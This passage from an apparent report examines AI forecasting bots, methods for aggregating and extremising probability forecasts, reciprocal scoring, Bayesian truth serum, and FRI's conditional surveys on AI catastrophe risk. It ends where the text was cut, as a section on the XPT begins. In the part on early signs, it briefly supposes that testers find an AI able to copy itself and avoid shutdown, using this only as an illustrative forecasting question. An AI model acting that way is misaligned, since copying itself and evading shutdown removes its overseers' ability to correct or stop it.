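These results have made one of Good Judgment's arguments out of date. In July, it pointed out that Metaculus still reported the Pros winning every quarterly contest "by a large margin". That fairly described most of the contests published by then, but the spring and summer analyses came out later, in September and December.

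An AI won the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, and other AI systems took second and fifth place. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, told reporters that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, according to the Hindustan Times. His bot finished ahead of bots from four start-ups that had together raised more than $15 million. According to the article, the people who enter are not necessarily the world's best forecasters.

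The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on political and social questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he reports that he has changed his mind, although he likens the recent tournaments to exhibition matches. He works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, so he isn't a neutral observer. He now thinks that people often rely on judgement because proper analysis would take too long, whereas an AI can use historical base rates for almost every part of a forecast. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

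His explanation fits the evidence on human forecasters. Good forecasters look up base rates and spend time on a question, and an AI can do both easily. Metaculus's instructions for its own bots also resemble the project's courses from 2011. Each bot must write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer, and it must give extra weight to the status quo.

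### What parity covers

Most of the evidence for parity concerns events within a few months. Questions in seasonal Metaculus contests must resolve by the end of the season or soon after. ForecastBench includes questions about dates up to ten years away, but the superforecasters answered in July 2024, so nobody can score their three-year forecasts before July 2027 or their ten-year forecasts before 2034. A new AI system can join the main leaderboard 50 days after it submits forecasts, when only its shortest-range forecasts have had time to resolve.

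Officials often want to know what would happen if they adopted a policy, and AI systems may be weaker on such conditional questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that FRI tested this about a year earlier and found that the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The specialists he interviewed expected gradual improvement and thought that AI was still behind top superforecasters. FRI is also using the computer strategy game Freeciv to study cause and effect. Unlike with a real election, researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see how the outcomes differ.

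AI forecasts are already much cheaper than human ones for short-range questions. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from the company FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. An organisation that only wants a good probability for an event next month has little reason to commission a panel of people.

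LEAP also measures what experts believe, and even a very accurate AI can't replace the panel for that. For example, LEAP includes a question about how many panel members will still consider hallucination a serious limitation in 2030, and resolving it requires surveying them.

AI forecasters may also make such surveys harder to run. Human forecasters already use AI for research, and an expert with twelve surveys a year may be tempted to copy its probabilities too. If many did, the panel would appear to agree more than its members do, and FRI would be paying experts for forecasts it could get from an AI for a few dollars. FRI could check how much of each final forecast was the expert's own by asking for one answer before the expert consults an AI and another afterwards.

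## Combining many forecasts into one

FRI takes the median of the superforecasters' forecasts on ForecastBench, but there are several other ways to combine forecasts. The best choice depends on whether the organiser wants an accurate prediction or a fair summary of what people think.

### Why averages do well

Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 60%, 70% and 90%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.16, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.087. Their mean forecast, 73.3%, scores 0.071. The gap of 0.016 is the variance of the three forecasts, or their average squared distance from the mean. On every question, the mean forecast's Brier score equals the forecasters' average score minus the variance of their forecasts. The mean forecast therefore never scores worse than the forecasters do on average, and its advantage grows as they disagree more.

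The mean forecast can still score worse than most of the individual forecasts on a single question. If the event doesn't happen, the mean scores 0.54, worse than the 0.36 and 0.49 of the people who said 60% and 70%. But the person who came closest on one question will often be far off on another, while the mean is rarely the worst, so over many questions it usually scores better than most of the individuals.

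How much averaging helps depends on whether people make the same mistakes. If each person's error has standard deviation σ and any two people's errors have correlation ρ, the average of n people has error variance σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). If σ is 10 percentage points and the errors are independent, the average of 25 people is typically 2 points off. If the errors have a correlation of 0.25, perhaps because people read some of the same newspapers, the average is typically 5.3 points off, and adding more people cannot bring that below 5.

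Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) used the Good Judgment Project's data to measure how averaging forecasts improves accuracy, in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*. They split forecasters' errors into noise (random error), bias (systematic error) and missing information. For untrained people working alone, 30 days before the outcome, averaging improved the expected Brier score by about 0.05. Reducing noise improved it by 0.07, but averaging also increased bias and lost some information, which together worsened it by 0.02. Enlarging the crowd from 5 people to 75 helped only slightly. If most AI researchers underestimate progress for the same reason, surveying more of them won't correct the error.

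### Mean, median and odds

Another way to average is to convert the probabilities to odds and take their geometric mean. In the example, 60%, 70% and 90% become odds of 1.5, 2.33 and 9 to 1. The cube root of their product gives odds of 3.16 to 1, or a probability of 76%. The results of the averaging methods differ more when one person is nearly certain.

| Rule | Forecasts of 60%, 70%, 90% | Forecasts of 60%, 70%, 99.9% |
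|---|---|---|
| Mean | 73.3% | 76.6% |
| Median | 70% | 70% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 76.0% | 93.8% |

The median stays the same however extreme the highest forecast is, while the geometric mean gives an extreme forecast a lot of weight. That is appropriate when the forecaster is well informed, but dangerous if she is careless. A single forecast of 100% would make the combined forecast 100% regardless of the others, so Satopää and colleagues replaced forecasts of 0% and 100% with 1% and 99%.

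*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains a different weakness of the mean. If the best estimate from all the evidence is 90%, someone can err upwards by at most 10 points but downwards by as much as 90. Random errors therefore pull the mean towards 50%. Satopää and colleagues found that averaging on a stretched scale, much like averaging odds, removed nearly all of this distortion. Dropping the highest and lowest forecasts also helped with untrained people but made almost no difference with superforecasters.

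### Extremising

Extremising means pushing a combined forecast away from 50%. Baron and colleagues replace a probability p with pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ), which raises the odds to the power a. Squaring the odds in the example turns 3.16 to 1 into 9.97 to 1, so the forecast rises from 76% to 91%, which is higher than any of the three individual forecasts.

A coin example in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* shows how a combined forecast can correctly be more extreme than the individual forecasts. A basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone picks one at random, and two forecasters each see a flip land heads. Heads is twice as likely with the two-headed coin, so each forecaster puts the odds that it is two-headed at 2 to 1, or 67%. If they watched the same flip, the best combined forecast is also 67%. If they watched different flips, the second heads doubles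 the odds again to 4 to 1, and the best combined forecast is 80%, which is also what squaring the odds gives. But both forecasters say 67% in either case, so the organiser can't tell from their forecasts alone whether to extremise.

Squaring the odds works here because the chance was 50% before anyone saw a flip. In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) extremise away from the prior, the estimate one would make before seeing any forecaster's evidence. Suppose an event has a base rate of 5%, and two people with separate evidence both say 15%. Each has evidence that the event is likelier than usual, and Bayes' rule combines their forecasts into 37%. Squaring the odds instead gives 3%, which is below the base rate. An organiser could easily make this mistake by extremising forecasts of rare disasters away from 50%.

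Neyman and Roughgarden also calculate how much of the improvement on the prior made by someone with all the experts' evidence each rule achieves in the worst case. With five experts, the plain average guarantees 34% of that improvement and a suitably extremised average 41%. These figures assume that each new piece of evidence adds less than the one before. Without an assumption of this kind, no rule can guarantee any improvement. For example, if an event happens only when two coins land differently, and each expert sees one coin, both will say 50% even though together they know the answer.

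#### How far to push

Baron and colleagues looked for the best power on 80 two-option questions from the first year of the ACE tournament. For each question, they split forecasters into two groups by how they rated their own expertise.

| Forecasters and rule | Best power | Improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| More expert, mean | 2.43 | 21% |
| More expert, median | 1.78 | 9% |
| Less expert, mean | 3.08 | 29% |
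| Less expert, median | 2.34 | 17% |

The pattern fits their explanation. People who know they are missing evidence sensibly stay closer to 50%, and those who feel less expert do this more, so their combined forecast has to be moved further away from 50%. The median needs a smaller adjustment than the mean because random errors don't pull it towards 50%. The gains are probably slightly overstated, since Baron and colleagues already knew the outcomes when they chose each power.

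Anyone forecasting new events has to choose the power in advance. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, used a formula with only one adjustable number to avoid fitting it to the quirks of past questions. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, expresses concern about using even one such number.

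The choice of how to combine forecasts should depend on how much evidence the forecasters share. According to *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015), forecasts from a close-knit team need little extremising, while those from very different sources need a lot. Satopää and colleagues tested a method that extremises automatically, on the assumption that some disagreement comes from separate evidence. It was the most accurate of their statistical rules overall, but it did worse than the average on a stretched scale in crowds made up almost entirely of teammates, because teammates had already shared their evidence and their remaining disagreement was mostly noise.

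AI experts are probably more like teammates than strangers in how much information they share. They read many of the same papers and test results, and LEAP gives them all the same background material. Inside knowledge at AI companies is an exception. If ten experts say 80%, their agreement may be closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

### What the Good Judgment Project gained

The project used only its volunteers' most recent forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records, and then extremised the result, moving it closer to 0% or 100%. *Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the settings for the fourth year, which the project worked out from the first three years.

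| Setting | Ordinary teams | Superforecaster teams |
|---|---|---|
| Share of forecasts used, newest first | 20% | 73% |
| Weight of the most accurate person, relative to the median person | 16 times | 13 times |
| Extremising power | 1.5 | 1.32 |

Both powers are well below those that Baron and colleagues found. Sharing evidence within teams would explain some of the difference. The other two adjustments came first and had presumably already made the average sharper.

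Choosing better forecasters improved accuracy more than all three adjustments combined. A simple average of the superforecasters' latest forecasts scored 15% better than the fully adjusted forecast from ordinary teams, which had three times as many members. An organiser with good records of past accuracy should therefore focus first on whom to include, and then on the formula.

### Polls against prediction markets

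In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. If a contract that pays $100 trades at $60, the market's forecast is 60%. Anyone with evidence that the price is too low can expect to profit by buying, and their buying raises the price. Tetlock said in Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* that, in theory, markets should "always win" for this reason.

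The project tested the theory by randomly assigning more than 2,400 people to markets with play money or to polls, in which people state probabilities. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, a 2017 paper from the project, reports the results for 261 events over two years. Market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the polls, but team polls were more accurate than the markets once the project applied its three adjustments. The team polls' lead was largest early in questions that stayed open for a long time.

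The design of the markets may explain part of that result. Every buyer needed a seller, who can be hard to find when few people are trading. In the third year, the project randomly assigned about 1,300 people to this kind of market or to one with an automated trader that always quotes a price. Atanasov and colleagues found that the market with the automated trader was more accurate, especially on questions with few traders.

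The project used the automated version in the fourth year, when polls and markets covered the same 136 questions. The Brier scores below are half the published figures, to match the 0-to-1 scale.

| Forecasters | Market | Team poll with adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecasters | 0.108 | 0.102 |
| Superforecasters | 0.087 | 0.078 |

The polls' lead of 6% to 10% was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), but the superforecasters' lead of about 21% was (p < 0.001). Superforecasters mostly chose between the market and the poll themselves or stayed with the format they knew, so the comparison in the bottom row is weaker than the one above it.

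Organisers can also combine polls and markets. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) studied a market where traders stated a probability before placing each order. Combining these probabilities with the market prices gave more accurate forecasts than the prices alone, so the traders had information that their trades did not fully reflect.

### Summaries of opinion

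An extremised forecast is a poor description of what people believe. In the example, none of the three people thought the chance was as high as 91%. A market price also doesn't show how many traders disagree with it. LEAP is meant to show what experts think, so FRI uses other summaries.

FRI's headline figures are usually medians of medians. It takes each expert's 50% quantile and reports the median of these values. In 2025, Murphy and colleagues asked what share of American work hours people would spend using generative AI in 2030. The median of medians was 18%, a figure that a few extreme answers would hardly change.

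Medians don't work for a set of options whose probabilities must add up to 100%. Suppose three people each give 80% to a different one of three scenarios and 10% to each of the other two. The median for each scenario is 10%, so the medians add up to only 30%. FRI uses the mean for such questions. On average, experts gave a 23% chance to rapid AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance to slow progress.

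#### The pooled distribution

A median of medians also leaves out how unsure each expert is. FRI includes this uncertainty by building a pooled distribution, which averages everyone's full forecast. If one expert gives a 20% chance that the share of work hours will be below 10%, and another gives a 60% chance, the pooled chance is 40%. Experts state only three quantiles, so FRI fits a smooth curve to each person's answers and averages the curves, using the survey weights. Half of each person's probability lies outside the range they stated, and the result in that region depends on the type of curve used. Murphy and colleagues warn that the extremes of the pooled distribution are less reliable.

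For work hours in 2030, they report three ranges that are easy to confuse.

| Range | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Middle half of the experts' median forecasts | 9% | 30% |
| Median expert answers for the 25% and 75% quantiles | 9% | 28% |
| Middle half of the pooled distribution | 7.3% | 34.6% |

The top row shows only how much experts disagree about the central estimate. The second row shows roughly how unsure a typical expert is, although its two ends may come from different people. The pooled range is wider than either because it includes both disagreement and uncertainty.

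#### Uncertainty and disagreement

The variance of a pooled distribution splits exactly into these two parts. If Clara expects AI to assist with 10% of work hours, with a standard deviation of 4 points, and David expects 30%, with a standard deviation of 8 points, the pool's mean is 20%.

If one person's forecast has mean m and variance s², and the pool has mean M, then an outcome Y drawn from that forecast differs from M by (Y − m) + (m − M). The average square of this difference is s² + (m − M)², because Y − m averages zero, which makes the cross term zero. Clara's forecast contributes 16 + 100 = 116, and David's contributes 64 + 100 = 164.

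Averaging the two contributions gives the pool's variance, 140. Of this, 40 is the average of the two people's variances (16 and 64), which reflects each person's uncertainty. The other 100, or 71% of the total, is the variance of their means, which reflects the disagreement between them.

Across all the LEAP questions on which experts could express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the variance to uncertainty within experts and 51% to disagreement between them. For work hours in 2030, the split was 53% and 47%. The pool's standard deviation on that question was 22 points, so a typical expert's own standard deviation was about 16 points and the standard deviation of the experts' means was about 15. A minister who consulted only one expert would miss nearly half the variance.

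Disagreement between experts also mattered more for later dates. Experts' uncertainty about their own forecasts made up 65% of the variance for 2025, where the pool's standard deviation was only 5.7 points, and 53% for 2030. This makes sense because experts start from the same published figure and have more room to diverge as the date gets further away. A few experts with unusual forecasts can shift the split, though, because variance squares each forecast's distance from the mean.

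#### Calibrated experts, miscalibrated pool

A pooled distribution can be too wide even if every expert is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a firm has two shops whose monthly profits vary independently, each with a mean of £50,000 and a standard deviation of £10,000. Each manager knows only her own shop's profit and forecasts the firm's total. Each forecast should have a standard deviation of £10,000, because the other shop's profit varies by that much.

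Pooling the managers' forecasts adds their disagreement to this uncertainty, giving the pool a standard deviation of typically about £12,000. The midpoint of the two forecasts misses the true total by about £7,000, because averaging brings in half of what each manager is missing. The total will therefore fall near the middle of the pool more often than the pool implies. Someone who knew how the managers' evidence fitted together could add the two profits to get the exact total.

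Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their pool may not be the most accurate way to combine forecasts. But the extra width might help. The specialists in *Expert Political Judgment* were badly overconfident, and pooling forecasts that are individually too narrow could produce one that is about right. Nobody can tell whether the extra width helps or hurts the accuracy of LEAP's forecasts for 2030 until enough of them have resolved.

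#### Two camps

A median can also hide a split among experts. Suppose 51 experts give an event a 90% chance and 50 give it a 10% chance. The median is 90%, but if one of the 51 switches to 10%, the median drops to 10%. The mean stays close to 50% in both cases, although no expert gave a forecast near 50%.

Experts' answers to LEAP's question about the Millennium Prize Problems varied widely. In 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one of the problems by 2040. A quarter gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%. These figures could come from two opposed camps or from opinions spread evenly across the scale, and a chart of the individual answers would show which.

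## Questions whose answers come too late to score

FRI can ask LEAP's experts for forecasts for 2100, but it can't wait for the outcomes before deciding whom to reward, because the average expert was 37 in 2025 and would turn 112 in 2100.

Questions about extinction are even harder to score, because nobody would be left to pay if it happened. Suppose the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) promised to pay forecasters or their heirs in 2101 according to their Brier scores. This score normally rewards people for reporting what they believe. But a forecaster who believes there is a 10% chance of extinction by 2100 would earn the most by forecasting 0%, because she or her heirs could collect only if humanity survived.

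*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) says that forecasters of existential risk get slow feedback on their accuracy and have few good short-term substitutes for the outcome. It proposes adding intersubjective questions, which an organiser settles by looking at what other respondents say. This can take days instead of decades.

### Reciprocal scoring

In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues developed and tested a method of this kind. The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and divides them into two teams that have no contact. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast. When the survey closes, the organiser pays people more the closer their predictions are to that median, measured by squared distance.

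If a forecaster knows only that the other team is careful and well informed, her own best estimate is also her best guess at theirs. Karger and colleagues express this in a model where she puts weight α on the truth and weight π on the prize. If T is her estimate of the true value and M is the average answer she expects from others, her best report is (αT + πM)/(α + π). When she has no reason to think the others are biased, M equals T and she reports T.

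The method rewards a forecaster for misreporting her estimate when she thinks the others are wrong. Suppose she expects an epidemic to kill 200,000 people, thinks the others will say 120,000, and cares three times as much about the prize for matching them as about the truth. Her best report is 140,000. Karger and colleagues answer that people have little reason to expect a bias in a team with an excellent record. However, that record comes from short-term questions.

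Teams could also settle on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century, who win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. In each case, nobody gains by being the only one to change their answer. But if everyone knows that one of the three always models carefully, and that careful modelling leads to 500 million, only that answer can win, so organisers need people with a reputation for effort.

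A forecaster also has little reason to use evidence that the other team lacks. Karger and colleagues reply that a large team will rarely miss anything. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding some fact, there is a 0.5% chance that none of them finds it. In a team of 12, about the size they used in their study of COVID-19, that chance is 28%.

#### Testing it on questions with answers

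In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people recruited online ten questions about the last day of that month, including the price of oil, the temperature in New York and the number of new COVID-19 deaths in India. They told one randomly assigned group that the five people whose answers were closest to the outcomes would win $100 each. They told a second group that the prizes would go to the five whose answers were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters, and a third that the winners would be drawn at random.

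The table gives each group's median error, measured in standard deviations from the unscored group's mean error. Lower is better. The medians are all negative because a few very bad forecasts raised the mean.

| Group | People | Error of central forecast | Error across all five quantiles | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored against outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Scored against superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
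| Not scored | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| The superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

On central forecasts, people scored against superforecasters and people scored against outcomes did not differ significantly (p = 0.40), and both groups beat the unscored group. Across all five quantiles, the group scored against superforecasters did slightly worse than the group scored against outcomes (p = 0.03), but its improvement over the unscored group was still about two-thirds as large.

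This was a favourable test of the method. The superforecasters were competing to predict the outcomes, so their answers were a good stand-in for the truth. Everyone also had recent data on questions that would close within four weeks. Two teams forecasting 2100 could only try to match each other's forecasts.

#### Agreeing and being wrong

Karger and colleagues also tried the method on questions that nobody can settle. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen accomplished forecasters estimated American deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021. They then estimated how many people would die if the government immediately adopted each of eleven policies or either of two combinations of them. The teams had no contact, but their rankings of the policies were similar, with a correlation of 0.83 for 2020. Of the 19 people who completed a later survey, twelve said they had always reported what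 they believed. The other seven said their forecasts had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average.

The combined median forecast for 2021 was 110,212 deaths, but the United States had recorded nearly 317,000 by 29 September. A forecaster who said 300,000 would have been far closer to the truth than most but would have earned a smaller bonus than one who said 110,000, assuming the other team's median was near the combined figure.

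Both teams relied on published epidemiological models, medical papers and news from the same summer, so their agreement was weak evidence that they were right. Agreement about AI in 2100 would be even weaker evidence, since nobody has seen how a comparable technology turned out.

### Bayesian truth serum

Reciprocal scoring penalises a minority that turns out to be right, but another method, Bayesian truth serum, can reward a minority. Drazen Prelec introduced Bayesian truth serum in 2004, and Karger and colleagues list it among their precedents. Each person gives an answer and predicts what share of respondents will give each answer. People earn points for accurate predictions and for giving an answer that proves more common than respondents predicted.

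Suppose 30% of respondents say that AI will probably cause a catastrophe, after everyone predicted that 20% would. Each of them scores ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41 for that answer, and each of the other 70% scores ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13.

People have a reason to answer honestly because their own opinions are clues to what others think. Suppose everyone starts out believing it equally likely that 20% or 60% of respondents hold some view. By Bayes' rule, a person who holds the view should expect that 50% hold it, and a person who doesn't should expect 33%. The average prediction falls between the two. Those who hold the view therefore expect it to be more common than predicted, so they have a reason to admit to it. The same reasoning applies in reverse to those who don't.

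Karger and colleagues cite research in which the method made people more honest in online surveys. But the method requires many respondents with similar starting assumptions. Honest respondents can also be wrong, so it is better suited to learning what experts believe about 2100 than to determining who is right.

### Letting the panel vote later

LEAP's own panel will vote later on the answers to some broad questions about AI. In 2025, FRI described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant. In the rapid scenario, it writes prize-worthy novels, outperforms any human software engineer and completes years of research in days or weeks. The moderate scenario lies between them. Respondents predicted what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for reality.

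The average expert's answers were 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid progress. In the first version of their report, Murphy and colleagues presented these shares as probabilities, including a 23% chance of rapid progress. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that FRI had asked experts to predict how panellists would vote. FRI agreed and corrected both the report and its forum post, which now say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

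The same difference arises in elections, where a pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that she will win. Three LEAP experts could all answer 23% while holding very different views about AI.

| Expert's own chance of rapid progress | Share voting "rapid" if it happens | Share voting "rapid" if it doesn't | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86% | 16% | 23% |
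| 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 40% | 50% | 5% | 23% |

For the first expert, the calculation is 0.1 × 86% + 0.9 × 16% = 23%. Only the second expert's answer equals her chance of rapid progress, because she expects every panellist to judge correctly. LEAP scores this question by squared error, so the best answer is the expected share. If it scored by absolute error, the first expert's best answer would be 16%, the result she thinks is far more likely.

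Asking for the chance that the panel as a whole will choose "rapid" wouldn't help either. If an expert puts rapid progress at 10% and thinks the panel has a one in ten chance of misjudging it, whether or not progress is rapid, she should answer 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% rather than 10%.

FRI could correct its wording but can't determine what respondents had in mind. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and one superforecaster wrote on the forum that he had misread it. Some respondents probably gave their own probability of rapid progress, so the 23% may mix two kinds of answer.

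Choosing a scenario also meant only that it was the closest match. Someone who expected even less progress than the slow scenario described would still have to choose "slow", and a vote for "rapid" wouldn't mean that everything in that description had happened.

FRI defended asking what the panel would say on the grounds that it wanted an answer it could score and trusts the panel's judgement more than any individual's. One of its researchers added that a stubborn panellist who will always call progress rapid can still usefully predict what colleagues will say. That is true, but readers can't tell from a single number how much reflects her view of AI and how much reflects her view of her colleagues. The critics suggested also asking for a plain probability. That seems worth the extra minute, even though FRI couldn't score it.

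### Early signs of a distant event

A panel that votes in 2030 can't settle what will happen by 2100. But events before 2030 can change what people should expect, and organisers can score forecasts of those events. A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens.

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10%. FRI asks her whether testers will find by 2030 that an AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown. She thinks this has a 60% chance of happening if the world is heading for a catastrophe and a 20% chance if it isn't. Her overall chance of such a finding is

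0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.24.

By Bayes' rule, her estimate of a catastrophe should rise to 0.06/0.24 = 25% if testers find this ability, and fall to 0.04/0.76 = 5% if they don't. FRI can score her 24% forecast in 2030 and check whether she changes her long-term estimate as she said she would.

A good early sign must distinguish between possible futures and have a reasonable chance of appearing. Suppose an accident has a 6% chance of happening by 2030 if a catastrophe is coming and a 0.2% chance otherwise. Seeing it would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 77%, but she thinks there is less than a 1% chance of that. Knowing whether the accident had happened would reduce the expected Brier score of her long-term forecast by 4%. The test for self-copying would reduce it by 8%, so it is the better question even though it would move her estimate less.

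Forecasting questions that resolve soon may typically do little to narrow disagreements about AI risk. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes an FRI project that brought together two groups with different forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2100. In the median pair of forecasters, one from each group, the forecasts differed by 22.7 percentage points. The project's researchers expected one of the best questions resolving by 2030 to close only about 1.2 points of that gap. By the project's measure, at least half of each group had a question that was at least 5–10% as informative as learning with certainty whether AI would cause a catastrophe.

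#### LEAP's ninth survey

The Forecasting Research Institute asked conditional questions about catastrophe in LEAP's ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) counts an event as a catastrophe if it kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The table gives the experts' median estimate of the chance of an AI-related catastrophe.

| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
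|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress raises the estimate fivefold for 2050 and 2100, and about twelvefold for 2030. Under rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100. FRI calculated AI's share of each person's estimate of total risk, and the median share was 67% under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress.

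To get an overall figure from these forecasts, a reader has to assign a probability to each scenario. Someone who gives slow progress 25%, moderate progress 55% and rapid progress 20%, and thinks the risk under moderate progress is between 2% and 10%, would get an overall risk by 2100 of between 3.6% and 8%. That range can be more useful to a government than a single number, because officials can update it as they learn how fast AI is advancing.

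The ninth survey also asked about a smaller event that could serve as an early sign. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Experts gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it occurs, would happen by 2031, which implies roughly a 15% chance by then. It isn't clear whether the event should raise or lower the estimate for 2100. It would be evidence that AI is dangerous, but some forecasters expected such warnings to prompt protective rules before anything worse happened. FRI would have to ask people for their long-term estimates both if the event happens and if it doesn't.

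Some of the survey's conditional forecasts will resolve soon. The median expert expected Americans to report $46 billion in cybercrime losses in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. FRI can score at most one of these forecasts, because only one scenario can happen. It can't score either of the forecasts for 2100 within the panel's lifetime.

### Separating capabilities from effects

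Two economists may disagree about future growth because they expect different AI systems, or because they expect the same systems to have different effects. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a study FRI carried out with academic economists between October 2025 and February 2026, separates these two reasons. Respondents gave the probability that an expert panel would judge each of three scenarios for AI progress by 2030 (slow, moderate and rapid) closest to reality. They then forecast growth, employment and inequality, both overall and under each scenario.

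| AI progress by 2030 | Economists' average probability | Median forecast of yearly growth, 2025–2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 2.6% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 3.3% |
| Overall forecast | | 2.5% |

Weighting the three growth forecasts by their probabilities gives 2.47%, almost exactly the overall forecast. The researchers checked whether each person's answers were consistent in this way and let people revise them. The scenarios also show how economists can expect substantial progress in AI and still forecast ordinary growth. Even under rapid progress, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, while the median AI expert expected 5.3%. Economists most often explained their forecasts by saying that businesses are slow to adopt new technology, as they were with electricity and personal computers.

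When the researchers split the variance in economists' growth forecasts for 2030, disagreement about growth within the scenarios accounted for 16% and disagreement about which scenario would happen for 0.3%. Nearly all the rest was individual economists' own uncertainty. These new results are evidence against Cunningham's 2025 argument that people disagree about AI's economic impact mainly because they disagree about how capable it will become.

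The second figure is tiny partly because economists expect the scenarios to produce similar growth. A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. Raising the chance from 6.7% to 20% adds only about 0.1 percentage points to expected growth. By contrast, the middle half of economists' growth forecasts under rapid progress ranged from 2.9% to 4.5%.

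The researchers also had to combine the slow and moderate scenarios, so a dispute over which of those two will happen counts as disagreement about effects. This probably doesn't reverse the result, because the median growth forecasts for the two scenarios are only 0.6 points apart. A more serious problem is that people may have imagined different AI systems under the same label, especially "rapid", which has no upper limit. The researchers acknowledge this but conclude from people's written explanations that most of them understood the scenarios similarly.

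### Conditional forecasts and causes

Slowing AI down would not necessarily reduce the risk by 8 points, the difference between the 10% risk under rapid progress and the 2% risk under slow progress. Rapid progress may be more likely in a world where countries are racing one another and ignoring safety, and the race might remain dangerous even if someone slowed the technology.

To illustrate the problem, Karger and colleagues consider a law requiring masks during an epidemic. Suppose the epidemic is equally likely to be severe or mild, and the law would cut deaths by 10% in either case.

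| Epidemic | Deaths without the law | Deaths with the law | Chance that the government passes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 300,000 | 270,000 | 80% |
| Mild | 100,000 | 90,000 | 20% |

If the government passes the law, the epidemic is probably severe, and the expected number of deaths is 0.8 × 270,000 + 0.2 × 90,000 = 234,000. If it doesn't, the epidemic is probably mild, and the expected number is 140,000. A forecaster who believes that masks save lives should therefore predict 94,000 more deaths if the law passes than if it doesn't, even though the law reduces expected deaths from 200,000 to 180,000.

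The same problem affects a headline result in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The median economist expected 55.0% of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2050 after rapid AI progress, and 59.2% after slow progress. The study multiplies the difference by today's adult population of about 270 million and attributes roughly 10 million lost jobs to AI. According to a footnote, worlds with rapid progress probably differ in more than AI, so the gap isn't a clean estimate of AI's effect.

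To isolate each policy's effect, Karger and colleagues had forecasters assume that the government would impose it immediately, with everything else unchanged, so forecasters didn't have to consider what sort of epidemic would lead to the law. But nobody can observe what happens both with and without a policy, so the researchers used reciprocal scoring, despite its weaknesses.

Another approach is to add more conditions. A question about an election and the economy can also specify whether the economy was already weak and whether the country was at war, so that forecasters compare the parties under similar circumstances. Ten such yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel but manageable for an AI forecaster. Alexander reports that at least one company is trying something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works. The method can adjust only for circumstances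 that someone thought to include.

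## What happened when experts and superforecasters debated existential risk

Conditional questions can show where two people disagree about a distant risk, but they don't give either person a reason to change their mind. In 2022, FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), hoping that debate would bring experts and superforecasters closer together. The two groups spent about four months debating threats to humanity, with prizes for the most useful contributions, but their views mostly did not converge.

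### How the tournament worked

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and climate change. Some accounts swap the two figures. Hadshar's post, written with FRI, gives the number of superforecasters as 80, but its table shows that 88 answered the questions on AI.

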